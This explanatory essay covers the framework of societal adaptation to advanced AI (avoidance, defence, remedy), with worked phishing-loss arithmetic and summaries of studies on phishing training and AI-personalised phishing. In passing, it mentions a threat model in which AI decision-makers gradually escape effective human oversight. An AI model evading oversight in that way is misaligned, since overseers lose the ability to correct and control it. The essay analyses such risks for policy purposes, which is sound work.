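# Societal adaptation to advanced AI: reducing harm after capabilities have spread

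## What societal adaptation to AI means

Societal adaptation to AI means reducing the harm AI does by changing the society around it, while taking as given what AI systems can do and who has them. For example, a bank that phones its customers before releasing a large transfer makes AI-written scams less profitable without changing any AI system. A developer that trains its system to refuse to write such scams is changing the AI system instead. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) defined adaptation and set out a scheme for it. They argued that it deserves much more attention in dealing with "advanced AI", meaning systems that approach or exceed human capabilities.

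### The basic terms

A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. For example, the ability to find flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a system that found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a common piece of database software, on its own in the summer of 2024. The system was competing in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. An attacker could use the same system to find the flaw without patching it.

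A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as better ones appear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts Gemini 3.1, Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as the leading models at the beginning of 2026, but in the same document it reports a clearly higher score for Anthropic's Mythos on a software-engineering test. Ordinary models may later be able to do what frontier models can do this year, and by then many more people will have access to those capabilities.

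Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more users. It can happen through products, cheaper training, or a leak. In 2023, Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and within about a week someone had put a copy online where anyone could download it.

Models can also spread without a leak when developers publish them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model this way. The trade publication CyberScoop cites early research suggesting that GLM-5.2 may match contemporary models from Anthropic and OpenAI in cybersecurity. The finding is tentative, but it shows why people worry about such releases. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer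 can stop further downloads through the usual channels but cannot recall the copies people already have, and by default does not observe how people use them.

A safeguard is a measure that a developer builds into a model, or places around it, to prevent harmful output. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon and using a filter to screen each request before it reaches the model. Safeguards are a type of capability-modifying intervention, Bernardi and colleagues' term for anything that changes which AI capabilities developers create, or who gets access to them and how. Withholding a model from the public is another type.

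The terms "misuse" and "accident" distinguish uses of AI by the user's intent, regardless of how bad the harm is. Misuse is use that aims at harm, while an accident is use that carries a worrying chance of harm nobody wants. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post in which one of the paper's authors explains the proposal to general readers, gives an everyday example of each. Secondary-school pupils who use open-source AI to make fake sexual images of women and girls are misusing it. Employers who let a language model sift job applications may amplify racial bias without meaning to, which counts as an accident even though the software works as sold.

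### Holding capabilities fixed

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as adjusting other aspects of society to reduce the expected negative impacts of AI, "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". "Expected" is meant statistically, so each possible harm is weighted by its probability. The quoted condition is a rule for comparing outcomes with and without these adjustments, though it is easy to misread as a forecast that AI will stop changing.

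A little notation makes the rule plain, though the paper itself manages without any. Let $H$ be the harm from AI, $c$ the capabilities that exist, $d$ how far they have spread, and $s$ everything else about society that bears on the harm (laws, habits, institutions, infrastructure). A change from $s$ to $s'$ is adaptation if

$$E[H \mid c, d, s'] < E[H \mid c, d, s].$$

The capabilities and their spread are the same on both sides. A capability-modifying intervention works on $c$ or $d$ instead.

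Suppose that, in the bank example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with an AI system and 5 per cent succeed, so there are 50 victims. The bank starts phoning customers, and the success rate drops to 1 per cent, which leaves 10 victims. The next year the system becomes much cheaper, more criminals have it, and they make 10,000 attempts. There are now 100 victims, twice as many as before the calls began. The calls still worked, since without them there would have been 500 victims, but someone who looked only at the yearly totals would conclude that adaptation had failed. They could also mistake a fall in victims for adaptation when it happened because the developer withdrew the system.

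Road traffic is a real and more encouraging example. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how road deaths rose along with the number of motor vehicles through much of the twentieth century. Deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing and cars were not getting slower. If the number of cars stands for diffusion and their speed for capability, deaths fell without a reduction in either. The post credits seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags, together with speed limits that the police enforced, safety campaigns and a change in attitudes to drinking and driving.

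The definition does not require this much, since adaptation can succeed while total harm rises. The example is also only an illustration, because the post does not estimate how much each measure, such as the campaigns, contributed. Although an airbag is part of the car, fitting one can count as adaptation because it does not limit what the car can do or who may drive it. Bernardi and colleagues mention airbags as an invention that helped society adapt. A speed limit is a clearer example because it changes how people drive without changing the car itself.

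### Adoption, spontaneous adjustment and resilience

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean avoiding harm from AI, though they grant in a footnote that the wider sense includes seizing opportunities. Adaptation in their sense differs from adoption, which is using AI to gain its benefits, although in ordinary speech a company that starts using AI is also said to "adapt to AI". A hospital adopts AI when it buys a model to read X-rays, and adapts to AI when it rehearses working on paper in case an AI-assisted attack takes down its computers. A software company does both when it uses an AI system to find and patch its own flaws before an attacker can exploit them, but plenty of adoption does nothing to reduce harm, and some of it adds new risks.

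People also adjust without anyone planning it. Pedestrians, for example, learn to look both ways. Bernardi and colleagues count this as adaptation because it lowers the harm from a given number of cars, but they don't expect such spontaneous adjustment to be enough. They note that pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom fell partly because pedestrians became more cautious, but also because of speed limits and road-safety campaigns. They want governments and companies to plan and pay for adaptation to AI, rather than trust people to get used to it as it spreads.

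Planned adaptation can be reactive, responding to harm as it appears, or proactive, anticipating it. Road safety was largely reactive. Complaints about unsafe cars peaked in 1965, after decades of deaths. The response to smoking was worse, because it took decades even after the damage was widely understood. As a proactive example, Bernardi and colleagues cite DARPA and its counterpart for health research, ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI systems that find software flaws to become widely available.

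Reactive adaptation lets people see what a harm looks like before they respond, so they waste less on dangers that never arrive. But by then people have already been hurt, and a measure that takes years to build will come late if the capability spreads in months. Bernardi and colleagues add that some damage may be irreversible even if it goes unchecked only briefly. The weakness of proactive adaptation is that it depends on guessing correctly which capability will spread and what people will do with it.

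In this framework, resilience is a society's capacity to adapt. A regulator that has engineers who can read incident reports and a budget to act on them makes a society more resilient, and the rules it then issues are adaptation. Having this capacity doesn't guarantee that a country will use it, and a country with little capacity can still get one measure right. The authors acknowledge that "resilience" has other standard meanings, and writers on AI often use it for almost any ability to withstand shocks.

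### Who made the proposal, and what they claimed for it

Jamie Bernardi and Markus Anderljung wrote "Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" at the Centre for the Governance of AI, with Gabriel Mukobi of Stanford University, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, and Lennart Heim, who worked at both the Centre and the research institute RAND. The first version came out in May 2024 and the third in January 2025. Anderljung and Julian Hazell had drawn up a "Misuse Chain" in 2023. The later paper has its own chain, with five stages from the development of a capability to its wider impact, and three kinds of adaptation: avoidance, defence and remedy.

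"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" draws on climate policy, where adapting to a warmer world has long stood beside cutting emissions. The paper notes that much of the effort to reduce risks from modest AI systems is already adaptation. It argues against the imbalance in discussions of the most advanced systems, where most proposals concern what developers may build and release.

They propose to correct the imbalance by adding adaptation while keeping the restrictions. In a statement at the end of the paper, they say their main worry is that readers might take it as a call to care less about capability-modifying interventions. They still regard those interventions as "a crucially important component of risk management", and they say that successful adaptation should not give developers licence to make risky decisions about deployment. Political decisions may not follow that position.

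The paper presents its framework as an aid to finding measures. It applies the framework to election manipulation, attacks on critical infrastructure and the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, and lists possible responses to each. The paper expressly makes no claims about how likely or important these threats are, or about the merits of the measures it lists, and it says that treating any one example properly would need vastly more detail. The framework would still hold if rerunning a manipulated election turned out to be a terrible idea, because it only shows where in the chain such a measure belongs. For the same reason, the lists can't be cited as evidence that adaptation works.

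### Nearby proposals of 2023 and 2024

A writer on an online forum had already used the phrase "AI adaptation" in 2023 for a similar project that also borrowed from climate policy. The writer worried that even if AI systems do what their makers intend, and the makers mean well, the benefits could take a long time to reach everyone. In the meantime, economic disruption might cause mass suffering, especially in countries outside the United States and Western Europe that had little part in building the technology. The writer called for research and policy to help people through that period. Bernardi and colleagues cover more risks, including deliberate misuse and systems that escape human control. They also hold capabilities fixed only for the sake of comparison, which doesn't require assuming, as the forum writer did, that transformative AI is more or less inevitable.

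The debate over open models produced the closest relatives. In a Stanford policy brief of December 2023, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, wrote that some interventions work better at choke points downstream of the model. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build applications.) Two months later much the same group turned this into a method. Kapoor and colleagues ask about marginal risk: how much an open model adds to the danger of misuse beyond what closed models or older tools, such as web search, already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out the six steps of their analysis:

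1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk from releasing the weights.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 3 and 5 closely resemble adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues find the underlying concept of defence similar or identical to their own, though Kapoor and colleagues limit it to misuse by bad actors and leave out accidents. The analyses also differ in purpose. In the six steps, society's defences are part of an estimate of how risky it is to release a model, so the result can inform the decision whether to release it. Bernardi and colleagues start with a model that people already have and look for what else to change.

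In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven common kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and bioweapons, and judged that past studies had mostly failed to assess the marginal risk clearly. They thought this risk was low in some cases, including automated searches for software flaws, but they were judging the models of the time and warned that the risk would change as capabilities and defences changed. Models have since become much better at finding software flaws.

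Bernardi and colleagues also cite a related idea from Krier's 2024 essay *Models on the Frontline*. Krier proposed using frontier models to strengthen society's defences against attackers who have AI, such as by improving cybersecurity or closing legal loopholes. This is also narrower than societal adaptation, since it concerns one tool for defence and leaves out most of what a government could do with laws or compensation. At the end of 2024, Zelikow and colleagues proposed in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that a coalition of states assess threats from advanced AI and prepare countermeasures before anyone knew precisely what the risks would be. This is proactive adaptation described in military terms. Krier's idea has persisted in computer security. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Washington think tank CSIS urges defenders to use AI to address weaknesses in American networks,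 arguing that frontier models with strong cyber capabilities have already arrived and leave little time.

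## The chain from an AI capability to harm, and three places to act on it

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation measures by where they act on their five-stage chain. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message written for one particular recipient. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same message. The tailored kind is more convincing, but until recently somebody had to research each target by hand. The five stages, with the example carried through them, are:

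1. **Development.** A developer creates an AI system with some capability. Here it is a general-purpose model that can write fluent, persuasive messages.
2. **Diffusion.** The capability becomes available to various users, including a cybercriminal.
3. **Use.** Someone uses the system in a way that could cause harm. The criminal has it write spear-phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer.
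4. **Initial harm.** The use leads to a first harmful event. An employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into sensitive information on the company's systems.
5. **Impact.** Further losses follow. The criminal sells the information to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

The chain can break at any point. A criminal who has the model may never use it this way, the messages may fail, or the stolen files may be worthless.

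Capability-modifying interventions act just before development or diffusion. For example, a developer could offer a model only as an online service and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. Adaptation acts later, just before use, initial harm or impact.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Avoidance reduces the harmful use of a capability that has already spread. The criminal already has the model, and the aim is to have him send fewer messages, or none. One way is to deny him something else he needs. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that companies make their staff's names and contact details harder to find. Another way is to threaten him with punishment, so that the attempt looks worse than his alternatives. Writers on military strategy call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment.

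Punishment counts as avoidance because it deters other people who have yet to decide whether to send such messages. It doesn't undo the original theft, and the court may sentence the criminal years later, when the foreign state has already built its copy of the weapon. Because penalties reduce harm through deterrence, Bernardi and colleagues place them before the use stage, and note that the main way to make a threat credible is to carry it out. A conviction deters others only if they hear about it, which is presumably why *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* calls for laws that the authorities enforce visibly, and for better detection of misuse. If the court also orders the thief to repay his victim, the order serves as remedy by compensating the victim and as avoidance by deterring other potential thieves.

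Defence reduces the initial harm once the harmful use has occurred. In this example, the messages have arrived, and the aim is to keep the criminal out of the company's files. Bernardi and colleagues list training that teaches staff to recognise phishing, and software that warns them about suspicious emails. They also suggest that the company give very few people access to its most sensitive information, and then only with the approval of other employees.

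Remedy reduces the impact once the initial harm has happened, which here means the criminal has already got into the files. If the company has placed false documents among the real ones, the buyer may build something that doesn't work. Documents are also often of little use without people with the skills to use them, so governments could weaken the incentives for such people to work for the foreign state. In the blog post's version of the case, where the criminal is running a financial scam, the remedy is insurance or compensation for the victims.

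A measure's category depends on where in the chain it takes effect, not on when someone carries it out. The company has to plant its false documents before the theft, although they only help after it. Punishment is carried out after a theft but takes effect earlier, by deterring people from stealing.

### Expected loss as a product

The three kinds of adaptation correspond to three factors in a simple formula, which is not in the paper:

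$$L = N \times p \times D$$

Here $L$ is the expected loss over a year, $N$ is the number of attempts given the capability and its spread, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the average loss per successful attempt. Avoidance lowers $N$, defence lowers $p$, and remedy lowers $D$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts in a year, that 3 per cent succeed, and that each success costs $200,000 on average. Then the expected loss is

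$$1{,}000 \times 0.03 \times \$200{,}000 = \$6{,}000{,}000.$$

If avoidance, defence and remedy each cut their own factor by 30 per cent, it becomes

$$700 \times 0.021 \times \$140{,}000 = \$2{,}058{,}000.$$

Three fairly modest measures have together removed about two-thirds of the loss. Achieving the same result through one factor alone would require cutting it by 66 per cent, which is usually much harder, so it helps to act at several points. But each added measure saves less than the one before. The first 30 per cent cut saves $1.8 million, the second $1.26 million and the third about $0.88 million. The value of any measure therefore depends on what is already in place, including restrictions on the AI system itself.

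All of this assumes that changing one factor leaves the others unchanged, which is unlikely because criminals adapt. Say the company halves the success rate to 1.5 per cent. If messages cost almost nothing to produce, the criminals can send twice as many, bringing the loss back to $6 million. Or they may target a company with weaker defences, which helps the first company but not society as a whole. But if so few messages succeed that the scheme is no longer profitable, some criminals will give up, and the defence will also have served as avoidance.

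A single measure can also change several factors directly, as Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge. When a company restricts its sensitive files to a few people, criminals have fewer employees worth deceiving and usually find less to take when they do deceive someone. Insurance reduces the victim's loss but may make a company less careful about its defences.

The average loss can also be misleading. Suppose 29 of the 30 successful attacks in the example cost $20,000 each and the other costs $5.42 million, for the same total of $6 million. A filter then stops about half of the small attacks, leaving 15, but misses the large one because a skilled attacker was behind it. The number of successful attacks falls by almost half, from 30 to 16, but the loss falls by less than 5 per cent, to $5.72 million.

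Even a correct expected loss doesn't show how the losses are distributed. An expected loss of $6 million a year could mean losing about that much every year, or a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $6 billion. A large company can pay $6 million a year out of its revenue, but a $6 billion loss would bankrupt most companies. If the loss is of lives, as it may be in the arms manufacturer's case, no insurance scheme can restore them. Someone choosing between measures therefore needs to look at the worst cases separately.

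### Does phishing training work?

The 30 per cent cuts were invented. Anti-phishing training is a useful real example, because companies already spend heavily on it and a large randomised trial has tested it. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system.

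In each of the eight rounds, between January and October 2023, the hospital system sent every employee one fake phishing email. The employees had been randomly divided into five groups of just under 4,000. Members of the control group who clicked on the email's link saw only an error message. In the other four groups, anyone who clicked went straight to a training page with either advice or an interactive exercise, and the material was either general or about the email that had just fooled them. Employees received ten different emails in different orders, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the training from the effect of an unusually convincing or unconvincing email.

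Training helped only a little. After adjusting for the email and other factors, Ho and colleagues found that the odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower in the trained groups (odds ratio 0.905, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). Their click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The choice of email mattered far more. When the email was about an Outlook password, 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked, compared with 30.8 per cent when it was about a change in vacation policy. By the end, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once.

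The effect was small partly because only people who clicked were sent to the training, so most never saw it in a given round. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues point out that completing the static pages brought no such benefit, which is some evidence against that explanation. Requiring more training for everyone wouldn't necessarily help, because employees who had spent more time on it in total did no better.

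The hospital system also required a yearly security course. Employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. This comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the main trial, but the results agree. They also agree with an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees that Ho and colleagues review, in which training had no positive effect and may have done some harm. The more encouraging results come mostly from laboratory studies, where volunteers sit and read the material.

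If successful attacks fell in proportion to clicks, training like this would lower the invented success rate from 3 per cent to about 2.7 per cent, and the expected loss from $6 million to about $5.4 million. That reduction could still justify the training if it were cheap enough, but Ho and colleagues doubt that it is, given the time and effort it takes.

Training helps less if the criminal needs only one employee to make a mistake. If he writes to 50 people, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of clicking, he has a 99.5 per cent chance of at least one click. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, he still has a 98.7 per cent chance. Training therefore looks much more useful when "an attempt" means one message than when it means a whole campaign against a company.

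The trial measured clicks, not break-ins, and tested one kind of training as a real employer delivers it. It did not test warning software or limits on access, so none of this shows that defence in general is futile. But the training, a plausible measure that appears on nearly everyone's list, did much less than people had assumed, and most measures on such lists have never been tested in a trial this large.

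### Phishing when AI writes the messages

The hospital system used the same ten emails for everyone, so this was ordinary phishing. With a language model, a criminal can write a separate message for each target. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested this on 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its regular awareness training. The click rate was 10.0 per cent for AI-written messages that drew on public information about the recipient, 3.7 per cent for a general message written by AI, and 4.1 per cent for a general message written by a person. Using AI to personalise a message cost about three cents.

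The researchers say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but the comparison isn't quite fair. They could personalise messages only for people they had found information about online, and most of the general messages went to people they had found nothing about. Among people with public information, the general messages had click rates of 6.0 per cent (AI) and 4.7 per cent (human), so personalisation roughly doubled the click rate. That is still a far bigger increase than the reduction from the hospital's training, though the two studies involved different people and different emails.

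A senior researcher also wrote to 100 of the staff by hand, spending about seven minutes on each message, and staff clicked on 24.2 per cent of the messages that arrived. A skilled person still did much better than these models, which were small and ran on the researchers' own hardware. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, argues that the figures understate the real danger, because criminals can use stronger models and their victims may not have been warned or trained.

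A smaller experiment found no gap between AI and human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported click rates of 54 per cent for human experts, 54 per cent for fully automated AI and 56 per cent for AI with human help, against 12 per cent in a control group. With only 101 participants across the four groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between experts and AI. Its click rates were also much higher than those in the larger experiment, which shows how much such rates depend on the people and emails tested. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that participants tended to be less suspicious of AI-written emails that they found more personal. This is weaker evidence that AI can write persuasive phishing emails, because participants rated the emails instead of deciding whether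 to click in their own inboxes.

In the formula, cheap personalisation raises both the number of tailored attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. Czybik and colleagues also tested a defence that might lower these factors, the university's commercial spam filter, which flagged 1 of their 3,949 messages. A filter could have caught many more once someone noticed the recurring sender names, but a criminal can change the names.

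Their results give mixed support to the proposal to hide staff details. The researchers found public information for only about half of the staff and could not personalise messages to the rest, which supports this kind of avoidance. Yet among people with public information, those with the most of it were the least likely to click, at 6.3 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for everyone else. When the models had plenty of material, they seem to have used fewer of the concrete details that made the other messages convincing. Shortening a long public profile might therefore achieve nothing, or even help attackers, at least until they get a better model. A university also can't remove its staff from public view altogether.

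Czybik and colleagues put most of their trust in technical measures that limit what a successful message can lead to. These include asking for a second proof of identity at login, dividing the network, and giving each account only the access its owner needs. BIFOLD likewise advises organisations to assume that criminals will get into some accounts. Such measures could be defence or remedy, depending on what the initial harm is.

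### Where the initial harm begins

Bernardi and colleagues cut the spear-phishing case in two different places. In the paper, the initial harm occurs when the criminal gains access to the sensitive information. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, it occurs when he steals someone's login credentials, which is a step earlier. Some measures change category when the cut moves:

| Measure | If the initial harm is a stolen password | If the initial harm is access to sensitive files |
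|---|---|---|
| Hiding staff contact details | Avoidance | Avoidance |
| Anti-phishing training | Defence | Defence |
| Second proof of identity at login | Remedy | Defence |
| A colleague's approval to open sensitive files | Remedy | Defence |
| False documents on the server | Remedy | Remedy |

The expected loss stays the same. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 attempts get the criminal a password, that one stolen password in five gets him into the files, and that a password which opens nothing costs nothing. Cutting at the password gives a higher chance of success and a lower average loss:

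$$1{,}000 \times 0.15 \times \$40{,}000 = \$6{,}000{,}000.$$

Cutting at the files gives the original sum of 1,000 attempts, a 3 per cent chance of success and a loss of $200,000 per success. If the company then requires a second proof of identity, only one stolen password in ten gets the criminal into the files, half the previous rate. An analyst who cuts at the password will report that the average loss has halved to $20,000, while one who cuts at the files will report that the chance of success has halved to 1.5 per cent, but both will calculate a total expected loss of $3 million.

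So the choice does no harm within a single analysis if the analyst applies it consistently, but it can mislead people who compare analyses. Two consultants could agree on every fact about a company, yet one could say it neglects defence and the other that it neglects remedy. Claims about how much a country spends on each kind of adaptation have the same problem.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend starting with the use, harm or impact one cares about and working out the other stages from there. A person responsible for a company's network would probably start with unauthorised access. She would then have to consider uses that involve dishonest employees as well as phishing, and impacts that include attacks on physical infrastructure as well as data theft. Someone who runs a consumer helpline might do better to start with the stolen password.

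The paper limits this choice by defining an initial harm, roughly, as an event that would by default leave someone worse off or violate one of their rights. "By default" means that a harm still counts even if a later remedy fully makes up for it. A stolen password and access to confidential files both fit the definition, but an unopened email doesn't.

In cases of misuse, the user's plan also helps identify the initial harm, which Bernardi and colleagues take to be the plan's first success. They acknowledge that the choice is more open for accidents, which involve no such plan. When biased software sifts job applications, for example, the initial harm could be the unfair score or the rejection that follows from it. If a manager reviews the scores before any rejections go out, the review is remedy if the initial harm is the score, and defence if it is the rejection.

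## Where restricting a capability ends and adapting to it begins

Moving the initial harm one step along the chain can reclassify a measure from defence to remedy, but the measure is still adaptation. The definition implies that a measure is adaptation if it would reduce harm even if every AI capability, and everyone's access to it, stayed exactly as it is. If it would achieve nothing under those conditions, it works by changing a capability or its spread, so it is a capability-modifying intervention.

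Training a model to refuse requests for scam messages is a clear case of capability modification, because it works only by changing the model. Export controls on advanced AI chips are another, since they keep some people from building or running powerful models. Spam filters and backup generators are forms of adaptation, because they reduce harm even when criminals' AI systems are as capable as ever. A spam filter can stop a scam message whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a hospital's backup generator keeps the equipment running when an attack takes down the grid.

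A measure that restricts something other than the AI can still be adaptation. In a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note that most leading companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous pathogens. If a company refuses a would-be bioterrorist's order, he still has his AI system but lacks the material he needs, so the screening is a form of avoidance.

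The same software can also restrict a capability or help people adapt to it, depending on where someone installs it. If an AI developer uses a program that recognises scam messages to screen a model's answers, users can no longer get those messages from the model, which Bernardi and colleagues count as capability modification. If an email provider uses the program to screen incoming mail, it is adaptation. Punishments differ in a similar way. A developer who closes a scammer's account takes away his access to the model, while a court that fines him leaves his access in place but discourages other people from running scams.

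### Measures that seem to be on both sides

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more people later. Bernardi and colleagues class this as a diffusion intervention, but they recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. The two positions are compatible. The delay limits who has access, so it is capability modification, and whatever banks and hospitals do during the delay is adaptation. Shah and colleagues likewise put staged deployment under access restrictions. In their version, the developer first releases a weaker model and looks for misuse before releasing the full one, which changes the capability as well as the number of users. A government that counted the delay itself as adaptation could let it pass without preparing.

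Watermarks are harder to classify as restriction or adaptation. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets software recognise the output as AI-generated. Bernardi and colleagues list watermarking among the safeguards a developer can build into an online service, but they also suggest it as a way to track where people have used AI. Shah and colleagues put SynthID, Google's watermarking system, under "societal readiness", alongside patching power companies' software.

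Treating watermarking as two measures resolves the difficulty. Adding the mark is capability modification because it changes what the model produces. Reading the mark, so that a social network can label a fake video, is adaptation, since the model stays the same. The distinction matters to the network because its detector will find nothing in the output of models that add no mark, and people who run an open-weight model themselves may be able to turn the mark off. The network could rely less on AI developers by checking the records that some cameras attach to genuine photographs, which Bernardi and colleagues list under defence.

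Bernardi and colleagues list AI systems that find and patch software flaws under defence, and want governments to encourage them. But a new system of this kind is a new capability, so it seems to conflict with the definition, which holds fixed which AI capabilities developers create. The abstract of their paper is more helpful, saying that adaptation reduces the harm from "a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". On that reading, only the capability that poses the threat has to stay fixed. Here that is the attackers' ability to find flaws, and the patches count as adaptation because they protect against attackers who are as capable as before.

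This works less neatly if the attackers get the new system too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 30 break-ins a year, and the patches would reduce them to 12 if the attackers stayed as they were. But the system leaks, the attackers use it to find unpatched flaws, and the actual number is 20. That is 10 fewer break-ins than before, but the number that adaptation prevented depends on which attackers we compare against. Measured against the original attackers, adaptation prevented 18, and the leak added 8. Suppose also that the leak would have raised break-ins to 50 without the patches. Measured against the better-equipped attackers, adaptation prevented 30, and the leak added 20.

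Both calculations are correct, and both give a net reduction of 10. Anyone who reports how much harm adaptation prevented therefore has to say which attackers they held fixed. Someone deciding whether to build the system needs the net figure, and should consider carefully who else will gain access to the system.

### Research on how AI systems behave

In their example about losing control of society to AI decision-makers, Bernardi and colleagues suggest investing in research to ensure that AI systems act as we want, and they classify this as defence. This looks like a mistake, because they classify making a model more likely to refuse harmful requests as a development intervention, and making a system pursue what people want is a more ambitious change of the same kind.

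Such research shouldn't be counted as adaptation just because it affects what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. The same is true of refusal training, which is one of the clearest examples of capability modification. Even if the research were adaptation, defence would be an odd category for it. The initial harm in this example is that AI systems make important decisions without effective human oversight. Making a system well-behaved would be remedy, because it makes that situation less dangerous without preventing it. Research on better ways for people to check an existing system does fit under defence, because it could restore the oversight.

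This classification matters because only someone who can change the system can apply the results. A hospital that buys an AI system can require a doctor to approve its decisions, but usually can't retrain it.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg draws almost the same line for technology in general. His "safety technologies" modify the risky technology, as carbon capture modifies a power plant, while his "defensive technologies" reduce the risk without modifying it. Techniques for making AI systems well-behaved would be safety technologies. Some cases are hard to classify under his distinction too. He calls crumple zones defensive because they don't change "the basic car technology", although a crumple zone is part of the car's body. Under the test, a crumple zone also counts as adaptation, for the same reason as an airbag. The classification matters little for the strategy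 Sandberg describes, which calls for speeding up both kinds of technology.

### Timing, stage and actor

Intrusion detection and false documents clearly count as adaptation, since neither changes an attacker's AI system, but it is harder to say which kind. Bernardi and colleagues list intrusion detection under avoidance in their example about attacks on infrastructure, because a state could find and neutralise threats pre-emptively. That is right if the state expels an intruder before he uses AI to attack, or if the risk of discovery discourages him from trying. If the alarm goes off during the attack while the power is still on, it is defence. In the spear-phishing example, where the initial harm is access to the files, an alarm that goes off after the criminal has opened them can only be remedy. The manager of a power grid has little reason to care about the category, but she needs the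 alarm to go off before the power fails.

Planting false documents counts as remedy because it only helps after a theft, but it could also serve as avoidance. If criminals know that companies do this, stolen files are worth less, and some criminals may not bother stealing them.

These cases are confusing because people tend to take one label to cover when a measure is introduced, at which stage it takes effect, and who carries it out. Bernardi and colleagues use their labels only for the stage.

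| Measure | When someone puts it in place | What it reduces | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Before others build or run the models | Development and diffusion | Government |
| Staged release | Before wide release | Diffusion | Developer |
| Prosecuting a thief | After his theft | Later attempts by other people (avoidance) | Police and courts |
| Patching a power company's software | Before an attack | Successful attacks (defence) | Power company, perhaps with a developer's help |
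| Planting false documents | Before a theft | Losses after the theft (remedy) | The company that holds the files |
| Backup power | Before an attack | Losses after the grid fails (remedy) | Hospital |

The stage doesn't determine when a measure has to be prepared or who has to act. A remedy may need to be prepared before the damage is done. A hospital, for example, has to order a generator before the first blackout to have power during it. Governments can restrict capabilities through export controls, and developers can help with adaptation; Shah and colleagues include helping power companies to patch their software among the things a developer can do about misuse.

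### Is a line this blurred any use?

Bernardi and colleagues seem to have misclassified research on AI behaviour under their own distinction between restricting a capability and adapting to it, and Google DeepMind's researchers classify a watermarking system as one of society's defences. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the distinction is useless.

The scheme is meant to help people find measures, not classify them precisely, so putting a measure in the wrong category does little damage. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one could map the steps leading to a harm onto the scheme in "various equally valid ways". If a company's security team asks what it could do once a criminal is inside the network, someone may suggest planting false documents, and it doesn't matter if a colleague has already put them on another list. The team would lose more by thinking only about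 the AI system and never asking the question.

This is a good argument for the three categories of adaptation, but Bernardi and colleagues also rely on the line between adapting to a capability and restricting it when they say that work on advanced AI pays too little attention to adaptation. Checking that claim requires deciding which side of the line research on AI behaviour falls on, and their own example blurs the line there. If this research counts as defence, as it does in their example, the imbalance they criticise could be much smaller.

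### Budgets, legal duties and claims of safety

Budgets raise the same problem. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes a funding programme for "AI resilience" with four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and AI's impact on young people. The first two are mostly adaptation, going by their descriptions. The third aims to secure human control of the models, and much of that work is likely to change the models themselves. The fourth could include adaptation, such as teaching children about chatbots, as well as work that isn't adaptation, such as building a safer chatbot for them.

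The foundation has promised at least $1 billion over a year, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, but that sum covers curing diseases and the effects of AI on jobs as well as resilience. The total therefore doesn't show how much is for adaptation. A funder who wants to know whether society is preparing for capabilities that have already spread has to apply the test to each grant.

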